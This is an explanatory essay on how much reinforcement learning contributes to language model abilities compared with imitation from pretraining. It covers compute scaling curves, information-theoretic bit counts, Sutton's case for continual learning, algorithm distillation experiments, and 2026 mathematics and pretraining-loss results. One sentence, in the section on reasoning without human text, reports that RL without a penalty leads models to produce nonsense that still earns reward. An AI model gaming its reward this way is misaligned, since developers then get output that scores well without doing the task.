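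RL was still a bargain at first because it started so small. The cost of multiplying RL by ten depends on how large it already is:

| RL computation before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training computation after multiplying RL by ten |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already using about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind, and concluded that cheap growth in RL was nearly over. Another millionfold increase in RL computation would take about five years of the world's electricity production.

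The low information rate can't by itself explain the shallow slope. A reader pointed out to Ord that if RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining, its line on a logarithmic chart would shift right but stay just as steep. The line flattens only if the information per token falls during training, which happens when attempts get longer. R1-Zero's answers grew by about one token per training step. If length keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only ten times the steps. RL would then need twice as many tenfold increases as pretraining for the same improvement, but Ord estimates that it needs three times as many. Ord agreed that information explains only part of the gap. Another likely cause is that companies increased computation faster than they wrote new problems,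 so models practised the old ones too often.

An open study gives a more detailed picture of the curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They found that the success rate R on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

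R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the amount of RL computation, and A is the ceiling that R approaches as C grows. M is the amount of computation at which the model reaches half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B near 2, as in the researchers' best recipe, the model reaches about 20% of its total gain at half of M, 80% at twice M and 99% at ten times M.

When Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The ceiling depended on the details of the method. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, even though a longer attempt supplies less information per token. A larger model had a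 much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL computation.

These curves are hard to reconcile with a single rule for how much computation RL needs. The best recipe took four times the computation to go from 20% to 80% of what its run could gain, while Ord's rule of thumb is that going from a score of 20% to 80% on AIME takes 10,000 times the computation. These are different measures, but the gap suggests that RL on one model with one set of problems brings quick gains that then level off, and that OpenAI's long, steady improvement needed other changes, such as new problems. Khatri and colleagues trained on the same 53,000 problems throughout, so the limit they found may come from the problem set as much as from RL.

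Cheng and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fitted their RL runs well. A short run therefore can't show whether a model is near a ceiling or would keep improving with every tenfold increase.

The research group Epoch AI gave a similar warning about Ord's conclusion. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that more thinking is often cheaper than more RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. But it calls the data on RL scaling limited and argues that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It also argues that RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of thinking would have solved before, a benefit that an exchange rate between RL and thinking can't capture.

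Ord's most pessimistic suggestion was that, with pretraining stalled, companies might no longer have a good way to turn more computation into more intelligence. That now looks wrong, because pretraining started improving again with GPT-5.3, according to the loss figures that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Ord's exchange rates could still be roughly right for the RL of 2025.

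### Byrnes's count of the credit

In July 2026 Byrnes used the information argument to support the broader conclusion that language models are still mostly powered by imitation. He estimated that if RL takes half of the training computation, it might supply only 0.01% of the information.

He also offered a way to divide up the credit for a particular ability. Suppose a model that produces random tokens has a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of completing some task. Imitation raises the chance to 0.1%, and RL raises it to 90%. Each doubling of the chance counts as one *bit of selection*:

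imitation: log₂ (10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits

RL: log₂ (0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10 bits

Byrnes made these numbers up to illustrate the idea, and he grants that the last 10 bits matter a great deal in practice. He considers RL's contribution large but imitation's far larger.

Long tasks don't much change the shares of the bits that come from RL and from imitation. In Byrnes's example of 20 steps in a row, RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%, which supplies about 3 bits per step and 65 in total. But imitation's total also grows with the length of the task, because random tokens would have to be right at all 20 steps too.

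The weakness of this count is that it starts from random tokens. Nearly all of the distance from there to a 0.1% chance of success is learning to write grammatical sentences and stay on the subject. A base model from 2020 and one from 2026 would both gain most of those 322 bits, although the 2026 model can do far more. The count is a fair answer to someone who thinks RL built the model's abilities from nothing. It is much less useful for explaining why this year's model is better than last year's, which is usually what people want to know when they ask whether the most capable systems need RL.

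A reader of Byrnes's article made a related objection. Pretraining fills a model with facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for, and these take up a lot of bits. A general method of reasoning or learning may take very few, since a programmer can write a complete RL algorithm in about 500 lines of code. At around 40 characters a line, that is 160,000 bits, or 3% of the most that R1-Zero's rewards could have supplied. Byrnes replied that pretraining also teaches goals and ways of acting, because human text is full of people wanting things and trying to get them. Neither side has a way to measure which bits a model's general ability comes from, or in what proportion.

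### Few bits about the right thing

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, had at first found the information argument convincing and was puzzled that RL works so well. Two days after Byrnes's article, he published an explanation that he called speculative. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, and most tokens have little to do with completing a task, whereas the reward in RL depends only on completing it. He argues that RL therefore supplies few bits, but nearly all of them concern what the developers want, while the useful part of pretraining's signal is mixed with many corrections about wording.

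Yudkowsky's factoring example fits this account, since tiny improvements in predicting ordinary words would outweigh the benefit of learning to factor. RL on factoring problems would reward only that skill.

Millidge's account also explains why RL on language models behaves so differently from older RL. A program learning an Atari video game from scratch must learn everything from its rewards, including how to recognise objects on the screen, so it needs an enormous amount of play. A strong base model already has nearly everything it needs, so a few bits of information from rewards can make a big difference, sometimes within ten training steps. By the same reasoning, RL could not teach a model English from scratch. Millidge thinks this is why mid-training has become so important, because it raises the model's initial success rate and leaves RL less to change.

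Wang and colleagues nearly doubled the MATH score of Olmo 3's base model by choosing one of 20 two-token openings, a choice that takes just over 4 bits. The opening only brought out a habit from earlier training, so the result is consistent with what both Byrnes and Millidge argue. Byrnes recommended Millidge's article and saw no contradiction between their views.

Fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, a method called RAFT, gives the model at most one bit of new information per attempt, as RL does. The model wrote the attempts itself, so the only new information is the checker's verdict. This weakens Millidge's argument that the amount of information can't be what matters, which he bases on the fact that RAFT gives a correction at every token, as pretraining does, and still does worse than RL. Where RL clearly beats RAFT, part of the reason is that RL also learns from failures.

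Swamy and colleagues (2025) start from the same puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, which studies RLHF. By a basic theorem of information theory, the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the data it learned from, and the language model adds none by writing more answers. They also prove that RLHF and direct training on the preferences end up with the same model under ideal conditions, mainly that the reward model and the language model can represent the same set of preferences.

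In practice the results differed. The researchers trained two small models to summarise text, using one set of preference data and the same loss function for every method. GPT-4o then judged how often each model's summary beat one written by a person:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the recorded preferences | 49.7% | 54.9% |
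| DPO on the model's own new summaries, ranked by a reward model | 56.1% | 60.8% |

The last two methods started from the same SFT model and trained for the same number of steps. Doubling the steps of ordinary DPO brought the smaller model only to 52.2%.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations, and the best supported was that judging answers is often easier to learn than producing them. When a simple rule can tell good answers from bad ones, a reward model can learn that rule from fairly little data. RL then searches only among models that do well by a simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible models, so it needs less data to find a good one.

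If this is right, RL is needed for a practical reason, because the information is already in the data and a learner with unlimited data could get the same result by imitation. But the experiments cover preferences about summaries, and the researchers extend the idea to RLVR only by analogy. In RLVR, a program checks each new attempt, so each result can add information that wasn't in any training text. The reference answer to an AIME problem contains up to 10 bits, more than any pass-or-fail result, but it doesn't include the steps for reaching it, which the model has to produce itself in RL.

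### What the spending suggests

One reader asked Byrnes why companies would put 20% or more of their computation into a method that supplies so little information. If companies sensibly keep moving computation to whichever stage improves their models more, then at their current budgets an extra GPU-hour of RL is about as valuable as an extra GPU-hour of pretraining. Byrnes responded by rewording a heading. The old wording was that an hour of RL contributes far less to a model's capabilities than an hour of imitation, and the new wording is only that it conveys far less information.

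Pretraining's diminishing returns make this balance plausible. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, which has an exponent of 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the loss by only 11%. A company that already uses a lot of computation for pretraining therefore loses little by moving some of it to RL, even if RL is inefficient.

The budget argument has limits as well. Equal value at the margin doesn't imply equal total value, and RL would be worth almost nothing without the pretraining before it. The argument also holds only if companies know what each stage is worth to them. And GPU budgets don't reflect part of RL's appeal, which is that writing a program to check answers takes people much less work than writing full solutions for a model to imitate.

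Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the best split directly, using chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of considering several lines of play, and used RL to train them on puzzles. The reward was 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they found that

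score after RL = f(pretraining loss) + g · log₁₀ (RL computation / a fixed reference amount)

Here f gives a higher score for a lower loss, and g is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL adds. The slope g was larger for models that had pretrained on more games, so more pretraining gave a model a better starting point and made it learn faster from rewards. A check with a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics showed the same pattern.

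If the gain from RL depends on the amount of pretraining, part of that gain is due to both, which makes it harder to credit imitation and RL separately.

According to the researchers' formula, the best share of computation for RL rises with the total budget, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for a 680-million-parameter one. At small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the computation for pretraining. The best split also depends on the goal. RL steadily raised the score on a single attempt, but for the larger models it barely changed the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts, which extra pretraining often raised more. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes led the model to a correct move that it had given less than a 5% chance, and sometimes made it favour a wrong move even more.

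The 20% to 28% is close to some guesses about the leading language models, but this may be coincidence, because nobody outside the companies knows the real figure. Byrnes first wrote that RL's share might be above 50%, but he couldn't remember where he had read that and changed the figure to 20%, which came from a reader who had asked an AI model. Some public cases differ widely. R1-Zero's RL used about 4% as much computation as its pretraining, while Grok 4's launch chart suggests about half of the total. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used more computation for RL on its Composer 1.5 model than had been used to pretrain the base model. The article treats this as typical of leading laboratories, but Cursor's disclosure covers only its own model.

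RL's share of training compute also depends on whether one counts calculations or GPU-hours. RL spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less fully than updating the model does. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's top speed and RL only 5% to 20%. At the middle of both ranges, RL needs twice as many GPU-hours for the same number of calculations. A model whose calculations were split evenly between the two stages would have used two thirds of its GPU-hours on RL, and one that used 20% of its GPU-hours on RL would have done only 11% of its calculations there.

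This uncertainty hardly affects the information argument. Raising RL's share from 20% to 50% changes the ratio of bits by a factor of four, but the gap is a factor of tens of thousands or more. The uncertainty matters a great deal for the argument from budgets, because the share is that argument's evidence.

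## The argument that imitation cannot teach open-ended learning

Counting the bits in a reward leaves out everything else that a learner observes. Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main methods of RL and received the 2024 Turing Award, told Patel in the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that an agent learns from all its sensations and that the reward is a small but crucial part of them. A person who starts a new job learns what the clients like and how the company works, even though nobody scores each day. Sutton thinks that language models don't learn this way and that more imitation can't teach them to.

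### Learning from what happens

Sutton set out the general case with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (April 2025). Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises their paper as describing a shift from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations.

Sutton's objection to pretraining starts with what the model predicts. The model sees a situation and what a person wrote next, so it learns what people would say. It never acts, so it doesn't find out what its own actions would cause. The difference can matter a great deal. Suppose doctors give a certain drug mostly to their sickest patients. A model trained on the records would correctly predict that people who get the drug die more often, and it might wrongly conclude that the drug is harmful. Someone has to run a trial to find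 out. (Text does report the results of many trials, so a model can learn about those.)

Sutton also argues that a system can't keep learning unless it can tell whether it did the right thing. In RL, the right action is the one that earns reward. A language model in conversation has no such standard, and a surprising reply from the user doesn't change its weights. He concludes that pretraining can't even supply useful prior knowledge, because there is no goal for that knowledge to be about.

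That last step is the weakest, because a goal can be added after pretraining. DeepSeek's base model could solve some AIME problems before RL rewarded it for correct answers, and RL built on those successes. Patel made the same objection in the interview, pointing out that models trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because it is mostly computation, like planning, whereas in the physical world a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions.

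For goals that take years, Sutton relies on *temporal difference learning*, in which the learner keeps an estimate V of how well things will turn out. After each step it compares the old estimate with the new one:

V(before) ← V(before) + α · [r + V(after) − V(before)]

Here r is any reward received at that step, and α sets how far the estimate moves. The same bracketed difference also reinforces the action. If a chess program estimates a 50% chance of winning, captures a bishop and then estimates 65%, the capture is immediately credited with +0.15, even if the game lasts another 40 moves. Sutton thinks a person building a company over ten years learns in much the same way. GRPO reinforces actions only after the final result.

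Sutton bases his argument for learning on the job on what he calls the *big world hypothesis*. The world is so large that no training set can include the particular people, places and problems that one worker will meet, so learning has to continue after training. This argument doesn't depend on his view of pretraining, and Patel agreed with it. They disagreed about whether a language model is a good place to start.

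They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called it a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. Even if it is small, that addition is a large part of why people can build semiconductors and squirrels can't. Henrich's account also allows for both kinds of learning, since somebody had to discover how to hunt seals before anyone could copy it.

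### Variation, evaluation and retention

Sutton gave a more precise version of the argument in a speech in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he described discovery as producing varied options, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. Evolution and the scientific method both do this. A generative model produces plenty of variety, but if nothing evaluates its output, good new ideas get lost among the bad ones.

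Sutton was criticising generative models that work alone. He credited several AI systems with true discovery, including AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaProof (which writes mathematical proofs that software can check) and Claude Code (Anthropic's programming agent). A Go program can check whether a move led to a win, and a programming agent can run its code.

His conditions don't require a particular way of training the generator, though. Suppose a model trained only by imitation writes 1,000 versions of a program, a test finds the fastest, and the model's next prompt includes it. After enough rounds, the program may be faster than any a person has written. This process has variety, evaluation and retention, even though the model's weights never change. Sutton's own list of discoverers includes AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. It learned mainly from shapes that laboratories had already measured,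 so its training was closer to imitation than to RL.

The speech is therefore a better argument for using a checker than for using RL. RL also changes the generator, which a checker alone does not do. If a model needs 1,000 attempts to solve one problem and its weights stay fixed, a similar problem will take about 1,000 more unless the prompt helps. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, learned from every search, so later searches started with a better network.

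Sutton wants a system that does all of this continuously and keeps renewing its own network, because ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build one. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

### Byrnes's argument in premises

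Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), tries to explain why imitation would leave out learning itself. His argument has three premises:

1. A continual learner permanently changes its own weights, and so can build new concepts on top of earlier ones.
2. A model that imitates such a learner copies what it does at some stage of its development, and does not copy the process that changes it.
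3. A model whose weights are frozen can't make up for this with a longer context window (the text it can read at once) or with written notes.

He concludes that continual learning will have to come from a program that keeps updating the weights by some learning rule.

His examples of continual learners are AlphaZero, the human brain, and a program that learns Atari games from scratch. They acquire new ways of understanding the world, beyond keeping track of new facts. Current language models don't even keep track of new facts unaided. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that if someone explains a topic to a model in one conversation, the model won't remember it in the next.

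One reader asked why a model that records facts in a database and looks them up later wouldn't count as a continual learner. Byrnes replied by imagining a man from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 textbooks and told to invent a cheaper laser sensor. The man looks up a safety rule about pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser, a nanosecond or a beam is. He would need years of study before the database was any use, and that study would change his brain. The reply is convincing for entirely new fields, but less so for ordinary jobs, where most of what a newcomer has to learn is facts about clients and procedures.

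If the argument is sound, it applies to RL as well. A model trained with RLVR also has frozen weights when people use it, and Byrnes extends his claim to such models. The argument therefore gives at least as much reason to think that RL as now applied is not enough as to think that imitation has a ceiling.

### Imitating a learner

Byrnes imagines a transformer trained to predict the moves of an RL program as the program learns the Atari game Breakout, from its first random moves until it plays well. He expects the transformer to play about as well as the program it watched. But he doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next 10 million moves and find new strategies, as the program would.

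Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator could learn to imitate a system that learns by RL. If it had unlimited computing power and considered every possible program, it would eventually settle on the RL program itself. But a transformer can represent only what its layers can compute from the input text, and Byrnes considers it hopeless for a transformer with fixed weights to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights.

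In 2022 researchers at DeepMind had tried to imitate the process of learning. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran ordinary RL programs on thousands of small tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy attempts to the last. A transformer then learned to predict each action from the history before it:

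loss = −Σₜ log p(actionₜ | history before t, current observation)

This is the pretraining loss with actions in place of tokens. Because the programs improved during each history, the transformer could predict their actions well only if it also predicted the improvement.

Laskin and colleagues then gave the transformer new tasks with its weights fixed, and it improved from one attempt to the next by reading the record of its own attempts. In a task called Dark Key-to-Door, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a grid of 81 squares. Training had included fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, but the transformer came close to the best possible score on mostly unseen ones. A second transformer, which had imitated only expert play, failed to learn in most of the tasks. When the researchers started both with a record of mediocre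 play, the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly perfect, while the one trained on expert play kept playing at about the level of that record.

The transformer evidently learns something from learning histories that it doesn't learn from expert recordings, but it is unclear whether it learns how to learn. In the simplest task, Dark Room, the agent starts at the centre of an 81-square grid, has 20 moves per attempt, and earns a reward when it reaches a hidden goal. The agent can solve this by visiting new squares until one gives a reward, then returning to that square from then on. A transformer could learn this strategy without learning anything like a general RL algorithm.

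Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, work out what an ideal imitator would do:

p(action | history) = Σ_M p(M | history) · p(action | history, M)

M stands for each task the agent might be facing. The imitator estimates which task it is in, then acts as the original algorithm would in that task. If its context held the full history, the imitator would do whatever the algorithm would do next, and so keep improving for as long as the algorithm did. But in the 2022 experiments, a context of two to four attempts was enough for nearly optimal results. That is long enough to find a goal on a small grid but far too short to show an RL program's gradual learning, so recognising the task probably explains much of the imitator's success.

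Byrnes compares the result to someone watching a friend take 20 tries to beat the final opponent in a video game, then winning on their own second try. The viewer has learned how to beat that opponent, but not how to learn. He proposes a better test, which is to cut off the training data well before the teacher reaches its best performance and see whether the imitator goes on to do better than anything in its data.

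One reader suggested that a later paper had already shown this, but conceded after some discussion that the paper's graph couldn't settle it, because the teacher had probably kept improving after the point where the graph stopped. Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned from less experience than the original programs, but the programs had slightly better final scores.

The best evidence against Byrnes comes from much simpler learners. Another reader trained a small network to imitate UCB, an algorithm that chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. UCB adds a bonus to each machine's average payout, with a larger bonus for machines it has seldom tried, and picks the machine with the highest total. The network trained on 50 steps of learning and continued to learn correctly up to step 100. Ma and colleagues trained a transformer that compresses old experience into a fixed-size memory,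 and interrupted its training runs with 50 pointless steps. This transformer still matched UCB after interruptions of 100 and 200 steps, while an ordinary transformer with a long context did much worse.

So imitation can capture a learning rule and extend it past the training data, at least when the rule is simple. For ten slot machines, UCB stores only ten averages and ten counts, whereas a program learning to play Atari games changes hundreds of thousands of weights or more. The experiments don't show whether imitation could work at that scale.

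AlphaZero is an even harder case. Its learning rule is short, and one reader argued that a model with enough memory might learn such a rule from examples and apply it repeatedly. But the same reader pointed out that a transformer with D layers can carry out only about D sequential learning steps in a single pass. A large language model has around a hundred layers, while AlphaGo Zero's three-day run made about 700,000 updates. Byrnes accepts that a network with a billion numbers of working memory could in principle imitate another network's weights as they change, but he thinks that nobody could train it to do so in practice and that running it would take many times as much compute as running the original algorithm.

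That last point makes the question less important than it seems. Anyone who has AlphaZero's learning rule can run it, and has no reason to train an imitation. Imitation would be useful mainly for learners whose rule nobody knows, especially people. But their learning histories would be hard to get. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) calls the choice of histories the critical design variable, because they have to include exploration, failure and improvement. Most published text leaves these out. Laskin and colleagues got their histories by running RL thousands of times, so their experiment doesn't show that imitation can do without RL.

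### Notes instead of new weights

Byrnes defends the claim about frozen weights with another thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text with all linear algebra, and everything based on it, removed. They put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context window and ask questions that go beyond the books. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

His reason is that each idea in the subject depends on others. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. A person's brain changes over weeks of study, so she understands more of a chapter the second time she reads it. A language model goes through its layers once for each token it writes, in a fixed order, and later layers can't pass anything back to earlier ones. Byrnes argues that if understanding eigenvectors takes more steps in a row than the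 model has layers, the model can't understand them in one pass. The next pass starts again with the same weights.

One critic replied that the model can write down what it has worked out. If later layers find a useful way to think about matrices and put it into words, even the early layers can use those words in the next pass. Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material. Textbooks already contain good explanations, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors to this model within a single pass. The critic thought that RL might teach a model, though inefficiently, to write explanations suited to its own layers and to look for another when one doesn't help.

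As Byrnes says, nobody has run the experiment. His argument is still better than the one in his 2023 essay because he now identifies an ability that language models would lack, and a laboratory could test for it on a small scale with an invented branch of mathematics.

Some evidence comes from Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They asked models to write very simple programs in two obscure languages. One has only eight commands, and programs in the other, Befunge, run across a two-dimensional grid. The prompt explained all the rules and gave worked examples.

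| Model | Eight commands: print a two-letter word | Eight commands: copy five characters | Eight commands: sort five items | Befunge: print a two-letter word | Befunge: factorials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 10% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| o1 | 65% | 95% | 1% | 93% | 0% |

These models could sort a list in Python, and the prompt contained all the information they needed about the new language. They mostly failed anyway, as Byrnes's view would predict. But o1, which had much more RL than the others, did far better on two of the tasks, so a model's training affects how well it uses unfamiliar information in its context. These models all date from 2024 and are far weaker at programming than today's.

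Developers can also change the weights while a model is in use. In February 2026 the company Sakana described a method that turns a document directly into a small set of extra weights for a language model. Byrnes doubts that this adds new understanding. A slower method is to add a model's successful work to the next model's training data. One reader estimated that a context of 10 million tokens could hold about a year of a teacher's speech, enough to last a model until the next training run.

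Self-training with a proof assistant comes closest to the loop that Sutton describes. A model writes proofs in a formal language, a program such as Lean checks them, and the model trains on the proofs that pass before trying again. When a reader cited a recent success of this kind, Byrnes objected that people made progress in mathematics for centuries without a proof assistant, and said that time would tell. He accepts that such a system would be a true continual learner if it worked, because it keeps changing its own weights. It would also be a form of RL, since the checker determines which of the model's own attempts it trains on. Success would therefore weaken his doubts about language models and support the view that open-ended learning needs RL.

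### Learning to reason without human text

Han and colleagues go further and propose teaching models to reason by RL from scratch, then adding knowledge. They suspect that pretraining on human text holds models back, because a model can often predict the next word from surface patterns without learning the reasoning behind it.

The main evidence for this argument is an experiment with Go on a small 9×9 board. One network learned by RL alone. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then learned by RL, with a penalty for straying too far from what it had imitated. The RL-only network won every game against a network that had only imitated. Against the network that did both, it won 66% of games when the penalty was mild and 92% when the penalty was five times as strong.

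The penalty explains much of this. Han and colleagues expect that without it, and with unlimited training, both approaches would reach the same level of play. They argue that language models need such a penalty because RL without one leads them to produce nonsense that still earns reward. R1-Zero improved greatly despite such a penalty, but its developers kept updating the reference copy, which lets a model move far from its starting point.

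A second experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and multiple-choice questions about whether vectors are at right angles. The base model scored 89% on new questions. RL raised this to 93%, whereas SFT followed by RL lowered it to 80%. The SFT examples contained only answers, so the model learned to answer immediately, which left RL no reasoning to strengthen. This is good evidence against fine-tuning on bare answers, but it provides little evidence about pretraining, because all three versions had already been pretrained on human text.

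The proposal also faces a severe search problem. If a model chooses at random among 40,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token sentence is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Han and colleagues accept that RL from scratch on ordinary language is infeasible. They suggest starting with artificial puzzles that use a few symbols, gradually enlarging the vocabulary, and then transferring the network's middle layers to language. They have not shown that reasoning learned this way would transfer, and they acknowledge that badly chosen puzzles could limit a model just as human text might.

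### Blocks that need experiments

*BuilderBench* (2025) also tests whether current models try things out when they don't know the answer. In its tasks, an AI agent controls a simulated robot arm and has to build structures from blocks. The benchmark uses block-building because training could cover only a tiny share of the possible structures, so an agent has to experiment.

Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach (2026) report in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* that agents based on strong models of March 2026 (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) generally failed the hard tasks. The researchers looked closely at a version of the Claude agent that had three attempts at each task and wrote itself a summary of what it had learned, much like the notes that Byrnes's critics have in mind.

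In one task, the agent had to balance two cubes side by side on a single cube. Each cube is 4 centimetres wide, so the centre of each upper cube lies exactly above the edge of the lower one, and the first cube tends to fall before the second is placed. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners then extend 2.8 centimetres under each upper cube instead of 2, which is enough to support both. The agent recorded that the first cube had slid off, but it planned to place the cubes the same way again on the chance that they would steady each other.

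Another task was to stack two cubes in mid-air, which the robot can do by gripping both at once. After its first attempt, the agent guessed that there was an invisible platform, although a cube had already fallen to the ground where the platform should have been. According to Ghugare and colleagues, the agents nearly always took the action they expected to solve the task immediately, and seldom tried something just to see what would happen.

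These results support Sutton's view that models need to learn how to explore. They don't show that imitation caused the failures, because all three models had also been through a great deal of RL. RL on mathematics problems rewards a correct answer and gives no credit for an informative failure, so it may discourage experiments. The agents were also handicapped by working mainly from written coordinates, having no special training in controlling a robot, and getting only three attempts. They still solved many easy tasks, some with as many as nine cubes. Stronger models have come out since, so the failures are better evidence about the training methods of early 2026 than about a permanent limit.

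### Mathematics and long tasks in 2026

The strongest evidence that language models can make discoveries comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. According to the Xena Project, a group that works on formal mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. In November, a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

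No human text contained these proofs, so the models did more than repeat what people had written. This is consistent with Sutton's position, because he had already said that mathematics is unlike the physical world, and he credits systems that can check their work with real discovery. The claim that language models can only mimic is much harder to defend.

The results don't show that RL is unnecessary, because the models that produced them were also trained with RL. A more informative experiment would give the same 4,000 problems to the base model, with a proof checker and the same amount of computation. If it solved nearly as many, imitation and search would be enough for this kind of discovery, but if it solved almost none, RL would have supplied something essential, at least in practice.

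Before these results came out, Byrnes had argued that language models are good at using concepts from their pretraining data but bad at inventing new ones, and that mathematicians had not seen them produce useful new ways of thinking about a subject. A difficult proof doesn't settle whether they can invent concepts, because it may combine known ideas in a way that nobody had tried. By contrast, Évariste Galois's work in the 1830s on which equations can be solved with roots introduced ideas that grew into group theory, a new field.

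Byrnes's claim would be seriously weakened if a model developed a theory of that kind and then used it fluently to solve further problems without being retrained on it. No model has yet been shown to master ideas that far from human concepts. But the claim now concerns a much rarer achievement than discovery, since most human mathematicians never start a new field either.

Long tasks raise a similar question. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model can complete. A reader argued to Byrnes that an eight-hour programming task involves some learning, such as finding one's way around unfamiliar code. The reader added that ten years earlier they would probably have been convinced that a transformer could never imitate that learning. Byrnes replied that it wouldn't be learning for someone who had read 2 billion lines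 of code, because they could do the task by recombining what they already knew. Reading that much code would take about 100 years, day and night.

That is a reasonable account of eight-hour tasks, but it is harder to defend for longer ones. A months-long project depends on many facts and decisions that didn't exist when the model was trained. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that continues, it will become clear whether models with frozen weights can complete projects that long, which would test the claim about context windows more directly than a thought experiment can.

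Byrnes's critic also doubted that AI systems need to invent anything as deep as linear algebra to transform the world. Automating AI research, for example, might require only existing concepts from statistics, programming and machine learning, applied faster and to more experiments. In that case, a system without open-ended learning in Byrnes's sense could still build a successor that has it.

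## Pretraining loss and measured ability at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. Until late 2026, people outside the leading companies could hardly investigate this, because the companies kept their pretraining results secret. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling laws, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve.

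Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. That makes it useful for separating the effects of pretraining from those of RL. If two models have the same pretraining loss but one is much more capable, the difference probably arose after pretraining.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 40%. At 0.76, the probability is 47%. These gains multiply across tokens, so the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct text of a 100-token passage about three million times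 as much probability as GPT-4 does.

Pachocki writes that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and RL elicit them. He says GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, which led OpenAI to bring out the ability deliberately and build reasoning models. He also says OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs came once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI was using RL on its models throughout that year, so the better base model is a plausible cause of the breakthroughs.

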